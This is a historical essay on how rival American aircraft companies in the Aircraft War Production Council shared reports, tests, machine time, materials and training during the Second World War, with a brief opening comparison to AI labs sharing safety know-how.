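# Know-how sharing among rival aircraft companies in the Aircraft War Production Council, 1942–1945

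## American aircraft makers as rivals before 1942

Competing American aircraft companies used the Aircraft War Production Council to share technical reports, production methods, materials and machine time during the Second World War. Eight companies in Southern California formed the first council, known as the West Coast council, in spring 1942. People concerned with AI labs look back to it because those labs are also rivals, and it is still debated whether they should share what they know about making AI safe, or even more capable.

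Most of what the aircraft companies exchanged was know-how, the practical knowledge of how to design or make something. Such knowledge is held in reports, tools, routines and people, and is not set out in patents. In peacetime each company kept its know-how to itself. In *The 1943 Aircraft Year Book*, the industry's trade association, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, described the technical reports that the council circulated as "normally confidential" and added that without the council, only the company that ran an experiment would have seen the results.

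### Small companies and uncertain orders

In 1938 the American aircraft industry employed about 36,000 people, slightly fewer than the knitted hosiery industry. It delivered 900 military aircraft that year, and a contract for fifty planes was considered enormous. These figures come from *Industry and World War II*, a 1965 article by Harr, who then headed the aircraft industry's trade association.

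Orders were infrequent, and a company could run out of them. In 1938 Lockheed's only order was from Japan, for transport planes, when the British Air Ministry ordered 200 of a bomber version of the transport. This was the largest order any American aircraft maker had received between the wars. Airlines bought few planes. According to *The Jet Makers*, a history of the aerospace industry, American companies built only 42 civilian aircraft in 1938 that could carry five or more passengers. Exports made up a third of the industry's output in 1937 and perhaps half of its profits.

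Under these conditions a company depended on its next design. Until July 1940 the law required the Air Corps, the army's air arm, to award contracts by competitive bidding, and developing an aircraft could cost a company more than the army paid for it. Bell Aircraft of Buffalo is a well-documented case because it later sued the government over its costs. In *Bell Aircraft Corp. v. United States*, Judge Howell found that Bell had built three types of experimental aircraft under fixed-price contracts signed between 1936 and 1938, and that each price had covered only part of the cost. Bell carried the rest, about $1.5 million, on its books, intending to charge it against later production. Only one of the three types, the P-39 Airacobra fighter, received production orders. A company in that position could recover its development costs only by winning further orders, so giving its test results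 to another bidder would have made no commercial sense.

The same fear shaped how the companies dealt with outsiders. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes how they opposed small trial orders that would have let car makers learn to build aircraft, and disliked any plan for stand-by government factories. The larger firms were wary even of subcontracting, since a subcontractor that learned the work might become a competitor. *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the same history, attributes this to the "sharply competitive" character of the industry between the wars. Hamilton Standard, a propeller maker, was blunter than most, telling an Air Corps representative early in 1940 that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers and so had no interest in other companies making them.

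### Job shops, tooling and the assembly line

The members of the West Coast council made airframes, which are aircraft without their engines, propellers and installed equipment. Specialist firms supplied most of those other parts. Before the war the companies built airframes in what engineers call a job shop. General-purpose machines were grouped by type, and workers made a batch of one part, then a batch of the next, and sent the batches to an assembly area. There highly skilled mechanics built each aircraft from the floor up, making adjustments as they went, so no two planes of the same model were quite the same. This method suited small orders, because a company that expected to build only fifty aircraft would struggle to earn back the cost of special equipment.

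In line production, the aircraft and its parts move through a fixed sequence of work areas, and each part has to arrive where and when it is needed. Each worker repeats a few operations, which a newcomer can learn fairly quickly. The method fails if someone has to file and bend every part until it fits, so it depends on tooling (the jigs, dies, fixtures and templates that hold or shape parts so that they come out alike).

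According to Bell's accounts, the company made most of the fixtures for its experimental aircraft out of wood, for temporary use. In April 1939 it began tooling up for thirteen P-39s that the army wanted for service tests. Certain parts, such as wings and tails, had to be interchangeable between these aircraft. Bell therefore needed accurate duplicates, and it switched to assembly fixtures of structural steel, along with form blocks, jigs and templates. It spent nearly $1.9 million on P-39 tooling in 1939 and 1940. Little of this tooling would have served for another aircraft, because production tooling fits only one model.

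Aircraft companies borrowed the assembly line from car makers, who had used it for decades. But a car maker could freeze a design for a year before building it in quantity, while aircraft designs kept changing, and each change could require new tooling and stop the line. Harr notes that much of the industry was still using job-shop methods in 1942. So when the West Coast council began, its members were all trying to learn much the same unfamiliar production methods.

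### Why patents were not the obstacle

Patents had little to do with the secrecy. Since 1917 American aircraft makers had licensed their patents to one another through a common pool, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, so a company seldom had to fear a lawsuit for using a rival's invention. This largely settled the legal question for airframes, but there were exceptions among parts suppliers. Cleveland Pneumatic Tool and Bendix made practically all of the shock-absorbing struts for landing gear and held all the patents on them.

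A patent licence gives a company permission to use a design, but not the know-how to manufacture it. For example, a worker forms a wing rib by pressing thin aluminium sheet over a shaped block. The metal springs back a little when the press lets go, so the block's shape has to differ slightly from the rib's. The size of the difference depends on the alloy, the thickness and the tightness of the bend, and a company finds it by trial and error, spoiling a good deal of sheet. A patent on the wing would not include this information, nor would it explain where on the factory floor to fit the ribs, or in what order, to avoid keeping workers waiting.

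Pratt & Whitney licensed Ford, Buick, Chevrolet and Nash-Kelvinator to build its engines, which settled the matter of patents. By Harr's account, it still had to spend 100 man-years of production and engineering staff time teaching the four companies to build them, although all four were experienced mass producers. They and other licensees asked the aircraft firms for papers that any car plant would have had, such as time studies and process sheets, which list the operations on each part in order, but the aircraft firms had none.

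Secrecy was only one reason know-how stayed inside each company. A company could share its confidential reports by handing them over, but some know-how had never been written down. A rival could get that only by sending people to watch or by borrowing people who already had it.

### The call for 50,000 planes

On 16 May 1940, with German armies advancing through France, President Roosevelt asked Congress for "the ability to turn out at least 50,000 planes a year". The industry built about 6,000 military planes in 1940. According to the official history, it could have built planes at a rate of at most 15,000 a year that summer. H. M. Horner, then general manager of Pratt & Whitney, recalled that his company did not know whether the President meant a yearly rate or a total.

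William Knudsen, the former head of General Motors who was now organising production for the government, warned that 50,000 planes would take two and a half years. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, Roosevelt then endorsed a smaller first working programme of 28,000 aircraft by 1 April 1942. Orders soon passed that figure. According to *Time*, the president of the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce said in 1941 that the industry had been asked for about 44,000 military aircraft, 16,000 of them for Britain. It built almost 20,000 aircraft that year. In January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt raised the goal again, to 125,000 planes in 1943.

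On the day of Pearl Harbor, none of the combat-aircraft plants that the government had authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane, so the output of 1942 had to come mainly from older plants and their extensions. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* lists twelve major pre-war airframe plants, which together built more than half of the country's airframes by weight from 1940 to 1944. Five of the twelve were in Southern California.

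In June 1940 Congress cut the profit it allowed on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 per cent of cost, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They argued that nobody could estimate the cost of mass-producing a new model while wages and material prices were rising. Seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. The deadlock ended in October, when Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off the cost of new factories over five years.

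The government and the aircraft makers used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts for much of the work that followed. Under these contracts, the government repays the maker's audited costs and adds a fee agreed in advance. If the two sides agree on a fee of $500,000 for an order they expect to cost $10 million, the maker earns $500,000 whether the actual cost is $9 million or $12 million. The U.S. Congress allowed this form in its defence act of 2 July 1940 and barred cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contracts, under which a maker earns more by spending more. The same act let the War Department place orders without advertising for bids. Bell signed its first fixed-fee contract in August 1941, and its first two covered 2,392 fighters. The government repaid wages and materials based on the original payrolls and invoices, along with a proper share of overheads. A company on these terms lost little if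 a rival learned to build more cheaply, which may help explain why the companies later agreed to share know-how.

### Building the B-17 together, 1941

Boeing designed and built the B-17 Flying Fortress, a four-engine bomber, in Seattle. In May 1941 Roosevelt accepted a programme of 500 four-engine bombers a month, and the government needed more B-17s than Boeing could build. At the War Department's request, Boeing let Douglas and Vega, a subsidiary of Lockheed, make the aircraft under licence in California, Douglas at a new plant in Long Beach and Vega at Burbank. *Pooling Scheme* (1941), a report from San Francisco in the *Auckland Star*, called the step unprecedented, but the Air Corps had begun to form a similar pool the previous autumn for another bomber, the B-24, with Consolidated, Ford and a reluctant Douglas.

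Each of the three B-17 plants was to build complete, identical bombers with interchangeable parts, so Boeing had to share a good deal with the other two companies. A joint committee of the three companies supplied example aircraft and blueprints, according to RR Auction's catalogue note on a surviving Douglas drawing. Boeing also opened its Seattle factory to Douglas engineers and production experts, and a press photograph shows them studying a Flying Fortress there before the Long Beach plant opened. The Detroit Public Library lists the photograph, with the wrong model number, as *Boeing B-29 Flying Fortresses and Douglas Boston attack bombers*.

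Tooling must have been the harder part. For a wing from Burbank to fit a fuselage from Seattle, the fixtures in both places had to agree closely, and blueprints were a poor guide because mechanics in the trade were used to adjusting parts by hand. Harr describes how aircraft firms with licensees also had to give up managers and engineers they could not spare, and build the first parts and assemblies so that the licensee could try out its line. Boeing got some help in return from the wider pooling of work, though not necessarily as part of the same bargain, as it was building Douglas's Boston attack bombers for Britain in its Seattle plant. The official history counts Boeing, Douglas and Vega among the most effective production teams of the war.

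The B-17 pool showed that rivals could work from the same drawings, but it required less of them than the West Coast council later would. Boeing knew what it was giving, to which companies and for which customer, and every bomber built at Long Beach was still a Boeing design. The pool covered only the B-17. Boeing's next bomber, the B-29, was to be built at a new Boeing plant in Wichita. In a general exchange, a company that works out how to form a difficult alloy tells all the others, and they can use the method on competing aircraft. The company cannot know beforehand what it will get in return, or from whom.

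In practice the two kinds of sharing overlapped. A Douglas production man who had toured Boeing's plant came back with ideas that applied to more than the B-17, and a licence for that one bomber could hardly stop him from using them on Douglas's next aircraft.

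## How the West Coast council was founded in 1942

In March 1942, about nine months after Boeing, Douglas and Vega announced the B-17 pool, eight companies in Southern California agreed to a much wider exchange of know-how. They ran it through a non-profit corporation, the Aircraft War Production Council, Inc. The 1943 year book of the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce (now the Aerospace Industries Association) lists the founders as Consolidated, Douglas, Lockheed, North American, Northrop, Ryan, Vega and Vultee. The council was the first regional group aircraft companies had organised to speed up warplane production.

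### Date and membership

The Chamber gives only the month, and does not make clear whether the companies made their decision in March or completed the legal formalities then. March fits the other evidence. The Chamber dates the East Coast council to October 1942 and also puts it seven months after the West Coast one. *Time*, reporting on plans for the national council of April 1943, traced the idea to a decision "a year ago" by Donald Douglas, Robert Gross of Lockheed and other West Coast manufacturers to pool their companies' know-how. That date is too loose to settle the month, but it also suggests the spring of 1942.

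The eight companies that founded the council were all in Southern California. In December 1940 a Bureau of Labor Statistics report on labour needs, now catalogued as *Speeches; Aircraft Production*, listed the country's main makers of military planes, and its entries for Southern California are the same eight companies. Consolidated and Ryan were in San Diego and the other six had plants around Los Angeles, so a manager could visit a rival's factory and be home the same day. Not all eight were independent rivals, since Vega belonged to Lockheed, and Consolidated and Vultee later merged.

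Boeing was not a founder. Its main plant was in Seattle, about a thousand miles to the north, and the Bureau listed it under a separate area. The Chamber does not name it among the founders of either regional council. By the middle of 1944, Boeing was doing plastics research on behalf of all the companies, according to *Renegotiation of the Aircraft Industry*, a brief in which the Chamber asked the government to be lenient in taking back wartime profits. The Chamber added that "virtually the entire industry" now belonged to one of the councils. Boeing had therefore probably joined by then, but neither publication gives a date. The Truman Library lists no folder for Boeing in its *National Aircraft War Production Council Records*, but this is weak evidence against membership because it lists none for Ryan either.

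### Directors, committees and staff

Senior officers of the member companies served as the council's directors and met monthly to settle policy. Ten committees worked under them, whose members were, in the Chamber's words, "key men in their own companies armed with authority to act". A member whose company had an idle machine could presumably offer it at a committee meeting without first asking his president. The committees also met monthly and held special meetings on urgent matters. By the start of the council's second year, the committees and their subcommittees were holding about 25 meetings a month.

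The council had three divisions. The Production Division had six committees, which dealt with manufacturing, engineering and standards, materials, subcontracting, spare parts and accounting. The Manpower Division had four, for industrial and public relations, training, transport and housing, and plant defence. The Information Exchange Division had no committees. Its job was to pass information between the committees, the companies, the government and other industries. It was also building a library, and it consulted the Army and Navy before releasing information about the industry.

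John C. Lee, the general manager, headed the staff. The companies' employees supplied the technical knowledge, while the staff supervised projects that needed continuous attention, such as the exchange of reports. In February 1943 the council added an office in Washington. A single message from there could reach the right people in every member company, so each company did not have to make its own enquiries.

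Much of the committees' work had nothing to do with designing or making aircraft. For instance, the Manpower Division negotiated with the draft authorities over how quickly the services could take skilled men, and looked for ways to provide childcare for working mothers. It also arranged for workers to get petrol ration cards inside the plants so that they did not miss a shift queuing for them. The companies recruited from the same towns and their workers used the same roads, so none of them could deal with these problems alone. The Bureau had expected the country's aircraft workforce to grow from 205,600 in October 1940 to 455,500 by August 1941. By its figures, about 60 per cent of airframe workers were on the Pacific Coast. Such local crowding may partly explain why the first council was regional.

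### Whose idea it was

The industry presented the council as its own idea. In its 1944 brief, the Chamber called it "the aircraft industry's answer to the urgent need for a single agency" to handle problems of the war effort. It wrote that the manufacturers believed they could do more as a team than separately. *Time* likewise credited Douglas, Gross and their colleagues with the decision to form it. Neither account mentions a request from the government.

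These sources are not independent, however. The Chamber represented the industry, and in 1944 it was asking officials to let aircraft companies keep more of their profits. A story of rivals sharing their secrets unprompted suited that purpose well. *Time* may have got its version from the same executives, who were then promoting the national council.

Even so, the lack of any mention of a request is some evidence that none was made, because companies and newspapers were usually open about such requests. When Boeing, Douglas and Vega pooled the B-17, the Auckland Star reported that the War Department had asked them to. In 1941 *Time* reported that oil executives were forming a committee at the request of the Office of Production Management (OPM), the agency then in charge of defence production, and that the steel industry had already done the same. The aircraft companies had no obvious reason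 to hide a request and a good reason to keep one on file, since a written request could protect them under antitrust law.

A general or a Washington official may still have suggested the idea in conversation, without leaving a public record. The best evidence would be the minutes of the council's first board meetings. The Truman Library's collection includes folders on West Coast board meetings and on correspondence with Lee.

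### Pressure from Washington

The companies were under heavy pressure to produce. The government's goal for 1942 was 60,000 planes, about three times the output of 1941. The War Production Board, which replaced the OPM in January 1942, had doubts about the goal. Its new Planning Committee first met on 20 February. The board's chairman, Donald Nelson, had instructed the committee to examine whether 60,000 planes were feasible, whether enough raw material was reaching the factories, and how fully the industry was using its plants. According to *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (Civilian Production Administration, 1946), the three members discussed many topics, from scrap steel to housing near shipyards, but did not propose a council of aircraft companies.

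Washington's way of scheduling production also gave the companies a practical reason to help one another. *Discussion of Truman Committee Report*, a defence of the War Production Board's Aircraft Branch from spring 1942, describes the procedure. The Army and Navy issued a programme as a number of aircraft, naming a manufacturer for each type, and that manufacturer could begin expanding almost at once. The Aircraft Branch then added up the instruments, pumps and other items needed for all the types and compared the totals with what suppliers could make. It could arrange for the suppliers to expand only after this comparison, so they tended to lag behind the airframe plants. They had also been closer to full capacity to begin with.

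When an item ran short, the government gave it to the companies building the most urgent aircraft, and some of the others could not keep their workers busy for a full week. These companies still had schedules to meet, and a neighbouring company might have the parts they lacked in stock. This probably helped bring the companies together, though the connection is an inference.

The Truman Committee, a Senate committee under Harry Truman of Missouri, was investigating the defence programme, and one of its subcommittees looked into aircraft production. Its findings cannot have prompted the council's founding, because *American Aviation Daily* printed excerpts from them on 3 April 1942, after the council was founded. The senators mainly blamed the armed services and the OPM, rather than the companies, for poor planning "from aluminum ingots to finished aircraft". They also noted that West Coast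 plants were building several times as many aircraft as a year earlier, and approved of managers who had slowed their assembly lines when parts were short.

The senators wanted the War Production Board to set up a planning section under a production executive from the aircraft industry. The Aircraft Branch replied that it already did this work. Thirteen of its sixteen top executives had come from the industry, where they had spent an average of seventeen years. One was T. P. Wright, a former vice-president of Curtiss-Wright. Under this proposal, people the companies knew would still have run planning, so it is unlikely to have frightened the companies into forming a council.

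The subcommittee's inquiries may have mattered more than its findings. Some workers, seeing the lines run below capacity, had accused their employers of a deliberate slowdown, and the senators reported that these stories were making the public uneasy. The companies would have heard the accusations well before April. They had also faced harsher criticism in another congressional report, issued while the OPM still existed, that nineteen favoured manufacturers held most of the aircraft orders and loans while sixty others could get no substantial contracts. A council that pooled the industry's resources was a good answer to such complaints, but it is unknown whether the founders saw it that way.

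By 1942 the car makers were converting their factories to build aircraft and aircraft parts. The government was paying almost 90 per cent of the cost of such conversion and of new aircraft capacity, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Aircraft companies had long worried about training new competitors. The car makers had formed the Automotive Council for War Production at the end of 1941, three months before the aircraft companies chose a very similar name for their own council. The aircraft companies may well have copied the idea, and they may have wanted to show that they could organise mass production without handing it to the car makers. Both suggestions are inferences from the timing, the name and what is known of the industry's earlier fears.

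The company heads probably founded the council on their own initiative. The government placed most of their orders, paid for much of their factory space and decided who received scarce parts, so they did not need a formal request to know what it wanted. There is good evidence for the schedules, the shortages and the criticism from Congress, but no evidence that any of these led directly to the council.

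### Did the council need antitrust clearance?

US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, posed a risk for any body of this kind. Swapping a report on metal fatigue does not raise prices or reduce output, so the companies might well have won a lawsuit over it. But at a monthly meeting, the senior officers of eight competitors could also discuss wages, prices and who should bid for which order. Some of the council's official business also came close to dividing up work between companies. For example, one committee existed partly to spread jobs more evenly among subcontractors.

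Businessmen had reason to be nervous. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was known for bringing cases, and *Time* wrote in 1941 that many a manufacturer trying to cooperate with the OPM "imagined Arnold's hot breath on his neck". On 29 April 1941 Attorney General Robert Jackson tried to reassure them with a letter setting out what competitors could safely do. Fowler Hamilton, in *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency* (1942), reproduced the terms and explained how they worked in practice. He headed the National Defense Section of the Antitrust Division. Jackson's main conditions were these:

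- The OPM, or its sister agency for prices and civilian supply, decided whether an industry needed a committee and how to choose its members.
- The committee could collect information and make recommendations, but could not set policy for the industry or force any company to comply.
- If the government wanted companies to act, it had to ask each of them itself. It first cleared the general plan with the Justice Department, and then made each specific request in writing.
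- The department would not prosecute companies for following such requests in good faith. It kept the right to go to court to stop a plan that turned out to be against the public interest.

The West Coast council fit these terms poorly. Its directors set its policy, and its committees could act on what they learned without waiting for a request from Washington. It also covered only one region, whereas Jackson wanted committees that represented a whole industry.

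A second procedure came closer. In October 1941 Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, agreed that companies could discuss pooling their facilities and experience to win defence contracts together. The OPM had to request the discussions in writing, and the companies had to submit their plan to the Justice Department and could do only what an approved plan allowed. Hamilton names several regional groups that used this procedure, including San Francisco Defense Works, Inc. and the Toledo Defense Production Association. These groups resembled the West Coast council on paper, but the procedure was meant for manufacturers too small to get a contract on their own, and Douglas and Lockheed had more orders than they could fill.

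The meetings also worked differently. Under the War Production Board's rules, the board called each meeting of an industry committee, and its representative presided. Members could not meet without that representative except to prepare information or recommendations the board had asked for. Government representatives attended only "several meetings" of the West Coast council's committees a month by the Chamber's account, out of about 25. Most of the meetings therefore seem to have gone ahead without them, which suggests that the council was not operating as one of the board's committees.

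The legal risk fell sharply in the same month as the founding. On 20 March 1942 Biddle, Arnold and the Secretaries of War and the Navy wrote to President Roosevelt proposing a new arrangement, which he approved the same day. If either Secretary stated that an antitrust case would seriously interfere with the war effort, the Attorney General would postpone it, although he could appeal to the President. This allowed the departments buying the aircraft to delay antitrust cases against the companies that made them. The arrangement did not cover fraud against the government, and the Justice Department could resume a postponed case once it no longer threatened production.

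Congress offered firmer protection on 11 June 1942, in a section of a law to help small businesses. The section barred antitrust prosecutions and civil suits over any act that the chairman of the War Production Board had certified as necessary to the war. The chairman had to consult the Attorney General first, and the companies had to be acting on the chairman's written request or approval. This went further than Jackson's letter, which had only promised restraint by the Justice Department. Acts carried out while a certificate was in force also stayed protected even if the chairman later withdrew it or the war ended.

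Because the law allowed for "approval", companies could now propose an arrangement themselves and ask the chairman to approve it. A certificate for the council would therefore not have shown that the idea came from the government. The law applied only to acts done while it was in force, so it could not have covered the council's first three months.

No clearance specific to the council has been found. Hamilton lists many arrangements that had gone through Jackson's procedure, including one for aircraft companies to license certain patents to one another, but the council is not among them. His list gives only examples, and he completed the main part of his article before the letters of 20 March. The Chamber's accounts of the council in the year book and the 1944 brief do not mention clearance, and the Truman Library's folder list has no heading for antitrust. The Attorney General had to publish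 every certificate under the June law in the Federal Register, so any certificate for the council should appear there. Without one, the companies would have relied largely on the Army and Navy, which needed their aircraft and could ask for any lawsuit to be postponed.

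## What the companies exchanged and how, 1942–1943

The companies could most easily exchange know-how that was already on paper. When engineers tested a riveted joint, tried a new alloy or measured the airflow over a wing, they wrote a technical report, and an engineer at another company could usually follow it without help. Factory methods were harder to pass on because they depended largely on the tooling and the workers' skill. The companies also exchanged things that involved little or no know-how, such as wire, sheet metal and a few hours on an idle press.

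### The card index

The council's engineering committee used a card index to let engineers at each company know which reports they could ask rivals for. According to the 1943 year book of the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, now the Aerospace Industries Association, the index listed all of each company's reports. The Pacific Aeronautical Library, a Los Angeles library that served the region's aircraft industry, ran the index under the supervision of the council's staff.

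If a wing fitting kept cracking at Ryan, for example, an engineer there could look through the cards, see that Lockheed had tested a similar fitting, and ask for the report. Lockheed did not have to guess which reports Ryan might need, and Ryan did not have to store hundreds that nobody there would read.

The cards revealed something about a company's plans even if nobody asked for a report. For example, a competitor who saw a series of titles about pressurised cabins could guess what sort of aircraft the company had in mind. The Chamber did not explain who approved requests or whether a company could refuse one.

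In less than a year the companies exchanged 1,734 reports that they would normally have kept confidential. The monthly rate had at least doubled by early 1943, when they exchanged 407 reports in January and 403 in February. If the total includes those two months, they exchanged 924 reports in 1942, or about 100 a month. If it covers only 1942, they averaged about 180 a month that year.

It is unclear whether the committee counted a report sent to all seven other companies as one exchange or seven. If it counted seven, the 1,734 exchanges could represent as few as 250 different reports. The figures also do not show how many of the reports anyone used. At 400 exchanges a month, the eight companies averaged fifty each, or about two per working day.

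Some of the most useful reports may have been about failures. *The Passionate Engineer*, Time's wartime profile of Donald Douglas, attributed his company's smooth expansion partly to "an immense knowledge of what not to do in building planes". An engineer who finds that a joint fails under load has good reason to write it up, if only so that his colleagues don't try it again. With the index, engineers at seven other companies could avoid the same mistake.

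The companies could make good use of one another's reports because they were already in the same business. Engineers at Douglas and North American designed similar metal airframes for the same customers, so they needed only the result of a test and enough detail to judge whether it applied to their own aircraft. Test reports would not have spared Pratt & Whitney much of the work of teaching car makers, who lacked this background, to build its engines.

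### Pooled reports and shared tests

Seven times in the council's first year, the engineering committee gathered all the research the companies had on one subject, compiled it into a master report with joint conclusions, and gave the report to the engineers of every member company. The Chamber did not name the seven subjects.

Engineers could learn things from a master report that they could not learn from any single company's reports. Suppose each of the eight companies had tested a dozen samples of a new alloy and found one weak. One weak sample in 12 might be an accident, but eight in 96 would suggest that the alloy was unreliable. If seven companies found the alloy strong and one found it weak, that company would have reason to check how its workers were heating the metal. But someone had to compile the master reports, and the companies had few engineers to spare. This may be why the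 committee produced only seven of them while the companies were exchanging hundreds of ordinary reports.

The committee also divided up new tests. The War Production Board and the armed services kept proposing substitutes for scarce materials, and they needed to know whether an aircraft could safely use them. The committee gave each of these tests to the company best equipped to run it. It did the same when suppliers offered the industry a new product or service. Otherwise, eight companies might have run much the same tests on a supplier's new sealing compound.

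This saved engineers' time. *The Production Record* describes an acute wartime shortage of engineers and managers. Between the end of 1938 and the end of 1943, the average workforce of the five leading airframe makers grew from 3,500 to more than 100,000. The Aerospace Industries Association's year book calls the shortage of engineers one of the committee's most difficult problems. Too few were in training, and the committee expected to spend much of 1943 setting up courses to train more.

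Sharing tests transferred less know-how than sharing old reports did. The other seven companies learned whether a material was safe to use, but only the company that ran the test learned how to run it. The result was all the others needed to build aircraft with the material. Not knowing how to run the test would have mattered more if one of them later wanted to do similar research.

### Boeing's plastics and Douglas's wing data

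The companies divided some longer research projects in the same way. Boeing had already started research on plastics, so it did that work for all of them. In its 1944 brief to the government on wartime profits, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce claimed that this arrangement freed "several dozen highly trained technical men" for other work. The Chamber did not date the arrangement, but it may have come after the card index and the first master reports, since Boeing was not a founding member of the West Coast council.

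Unlike exchanging finished reports, dividing research weakens a company's ability to do research in the fields it leaves to others. A company that stops its plastics work because Boeing is doing it will, after a year or two, have fewer people who understand plastics and will have to take more of Boeing's conclusions on trust. The companies evidently thought dividing the work was worth this loss in wartime.

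Douglas's contribution was probably worth more to a competitor. The company had spent years and millions of dollars studying the aerodynamics of wings, fuselages and tails. The Chamber acknowledged that the results were normally trade secrets. During the war, Douglas supplied them free to anyone who needed them to "build a specific warplane" for the United Nations, as the Allies then called themselves.

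As worded, the offer was not limited to members of the council, or even to American companies. But a company could request Douglas's data only for a particular warplane, not for general study or a future airliner. The offer lasted only for the duration of the war, and it covered the results of the research, which would not by themselves enable another company to do such research.

These limits would have been hard to enforce. After the war, engineers would still remember what they had read. The distinction between warplanes and other aircraft was also weak for transports. Douglas's C-47 and C-54 military transports were versions of its DC-3 and DC-4 airliners, and Lockheed was building its Constellation airliner as a transport for the army. There is no record of whether Lockheed asked for Douglas's data, but if it had used them on the military Constellation, they would also have benefited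 the civilian version, which competed with Douglas's own airliners after the war.

### Production methods and training

The production committee studied manufacturing procedures, inspection, plant layout, record-keeping and how fully each plant was using its machines. It also worked on coordinating the companies' tooling. The Chamber listed production short cuts discovered by the companies' own specialists among the council's main achievements in its first year, but it did not describe any of the short cuts.

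Aircraft companies had good reason to learn these things from one another. Car makers knew more about assembly lines, but a post-war Harvard Business School report, which Harr quotes, found that airframes and engines were too unusual for their makers to adopt any other industry's techniques without revision. An aircraft company that had already revised those techniques was therefore a better teacher than a car company. North American was one possible teacher, since *The Production Record* lists the assembly line it started at its Dallas plant in May 1942, two months after the council's founding, among the industry's earlier ones.

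The committee's best-documented study examined how the companies formed aluminium alloys. The War Production Board's War Metallurgy Committee had requested it. Companies learned to form metal largely by trial and error, so if the study recorded which method each company used for which alloy and shape, it could have helped the others spoil less sheet. The Chamber did not report the study's findings or whether any company changed its methods afterwards.

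The Chamber's accounts do not show any named technique passing from one member to another. The Guerin process did spread through the industry. In this process, a press pushes a thick rubber pad down onto a metal sheet and wraps the sheet around a block underneath. The rubber replaces the upper half of a die, so the company needs to make only the lower half. However, Henry Guerin of Douglas developed the process in the 1930s, so other companies had years to adopt it before the council existed.

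It would be hard to give the council sole credit even for a technique that spread during the war. According to Time, Douglas was making almost as many Flying Fortresses as Boeing and a fifth as many Liberators as Consolidated, which had designed them. If Douglas began forming a part the way Consolidated did, its engineers might have learned the method from a council committee or from building the Liberator.

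There is better evidence that companies shared methods of managing workers. The national council's files at the Truman Library include folders for a Lockheed study called "Labor turnover: its causes and control" and for Consolidated Vultee's absenteeism charts and counsellor's manual. This know-how clearly reached the council, but the folders do not prove that another company followed the advice.

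The companies also passed on know-how through training, particularly know-how that nobody had written down. The council's training committee built up a library of training films and made two of its own. A newcomer can see in a few seconds of film how two workers on opposite sides of a panel keep their tools in line, which is much harder to convey in writing than the size of a rivet or the pressure of the gun.

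The films were also available to non-members. The companies exchanged information about their specialised engineering courses, and the committee ran two seminar courses for managers and supervisors. When a company announced new hiring plans, the committee drew up training courses to suit them. The companies had less reason to be secretive about this know-how than about Douglas's wing data. Most of it concerned basic skills that every company had to teach thousands of new workers, and a better way of teaching riveting would not reveal a company's next design.

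### Borrowed machines

A broken machine could hold up a whole assembly line. The production committee therefore arranged for companies to do emergency jobs for one another. They exchanged lists of their machines so that a company in trouble could quickly find out which company had the machine it needed. The company that did the job charged only its costs.

In one example from the Chamber's brief, a hydraulic press broke down at Consolidated's San Diego factory while it was making parts for wing ribs. Consolidated learned by long-distance telephone that a Douglas plant had a similar press that stood idle at night. It sent a crew there with its dies and metal in a fleet of trucks. The crew worked through the night, and by daybreak finished parts were on their way back to San Diego.

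Douglas supplied machine time. Consolidated had to bring its own dies because a press can form many different parts, while a die makes only one. It also brought a crew who already knew how to form that part. Douglas's staff did not need to learn anything about Consolidated's wing ribs, and the crew took its know-how home in the morning. A Douglas foreman who stayed to watch might have picked up something useful, but the arrangement did not depend on it.

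Emergency work must have transferred more know-how when the second company used its own workers, because they would have needed drawings, tolerances and perhaps advice on which steps tended to go wrong. The Chamber did not report how often this happened or how many emergency jobs the companies did in total, although it counted their technical reports exactly.

Charging at cost made the jobs easier to arrange. A company with a stopped line had little bargaining power, and without this rule a rival could have charged it a very high price for a night on a press. The rule also meant that the helping company made no profit, so it had to expect some other benefit, such as similar help when one of its own machines failed. The council's accounting committee helped the companies with the financial side of their exchanges.

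### Borrowed materials

The companies also helped one another when materials were short. The materiel committee created a simplified procedure for exchanging stock, and the companies used it regularly. Only about half of the exchanges supplied other council members, and the rest supplied outside companies.

A company could use another's stock only if both used the same specifications, such as the thickness of tubing. The National Aircraft Standards Committee, which the Chamber ran, was reducing the variety of materials, sizes and shapes that the industry ordered. Its main aim was to let mills make larger quantities of fewer products, but standard sizes would also have made borrowing easier. According to *The Production Record*, the Army, Navy and British were meanwhile standardising many bolts, nuts, pipe fittings and pumps through their Joint Aircraft Committee.

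The borrower also needed proof that the metal was sound, since weak and strong alloys look much alike. The materiel committee reported that it had established a uniform basis for certifying physical and chemical reports on materials. This presumably let one company accept another's test certificate instead of testing the metal again. The committee also responded to a shortage of firms able to redraw steel (pull it through a die to make it thinner) by finding local ones that could take emergency work.

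Exchanges of stock moved goods but very little know-how, apart from the exchange procedure itself and the common system of certificates. The companies could have exchanged materials on this scale without revealing anything about how they designed or built their aircraft. The exchanges were still important, because a single missing part could keep an aircraft from being delivered.

### The dive bombers at Coral Sea and Midway

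The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce's favourite example of companies sharing materials was 2,000 feet of braided wire that North American sent Douglas from its stock room. Douglas was building dive bombers for the Navy at its El Segundo plant and had run short of the wire, which connects an aircraft's metal parts electrically so that static does not build up between them. In its brief, the Chamber claimed that the wire arrived in time for Douglas to deliver dive bombers that played "a key role" in the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway.

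The dive bomber was the SBD Dauntless, which many people credited with sinking more tonnage of enemy warships than any other American weapon, according to Time. But the Chamber did not say when the wire was transferred, and the dates of the battles make its claim doubtful.

It is possible but unlikely that a Douglas aircraft with North American's wire fought in the Battle of the Coral Sea, which took place from 4 to 8 May 1942, less than two months after the council's founding in March. The American aircraft in the battle came from two carriers, the Yorktown, which had left Pearl Harbor in February, before the council existed, and the Lexington, which left in mid-April. For an aircraft with the wire to have been on board the Lexington, North American would have had to supply the wire to Douglas almost as soon as the council began. Douglas would then have had to finish the aircraft, and the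 Navy to accept it and ship it to Hawaii, within about three weeks.

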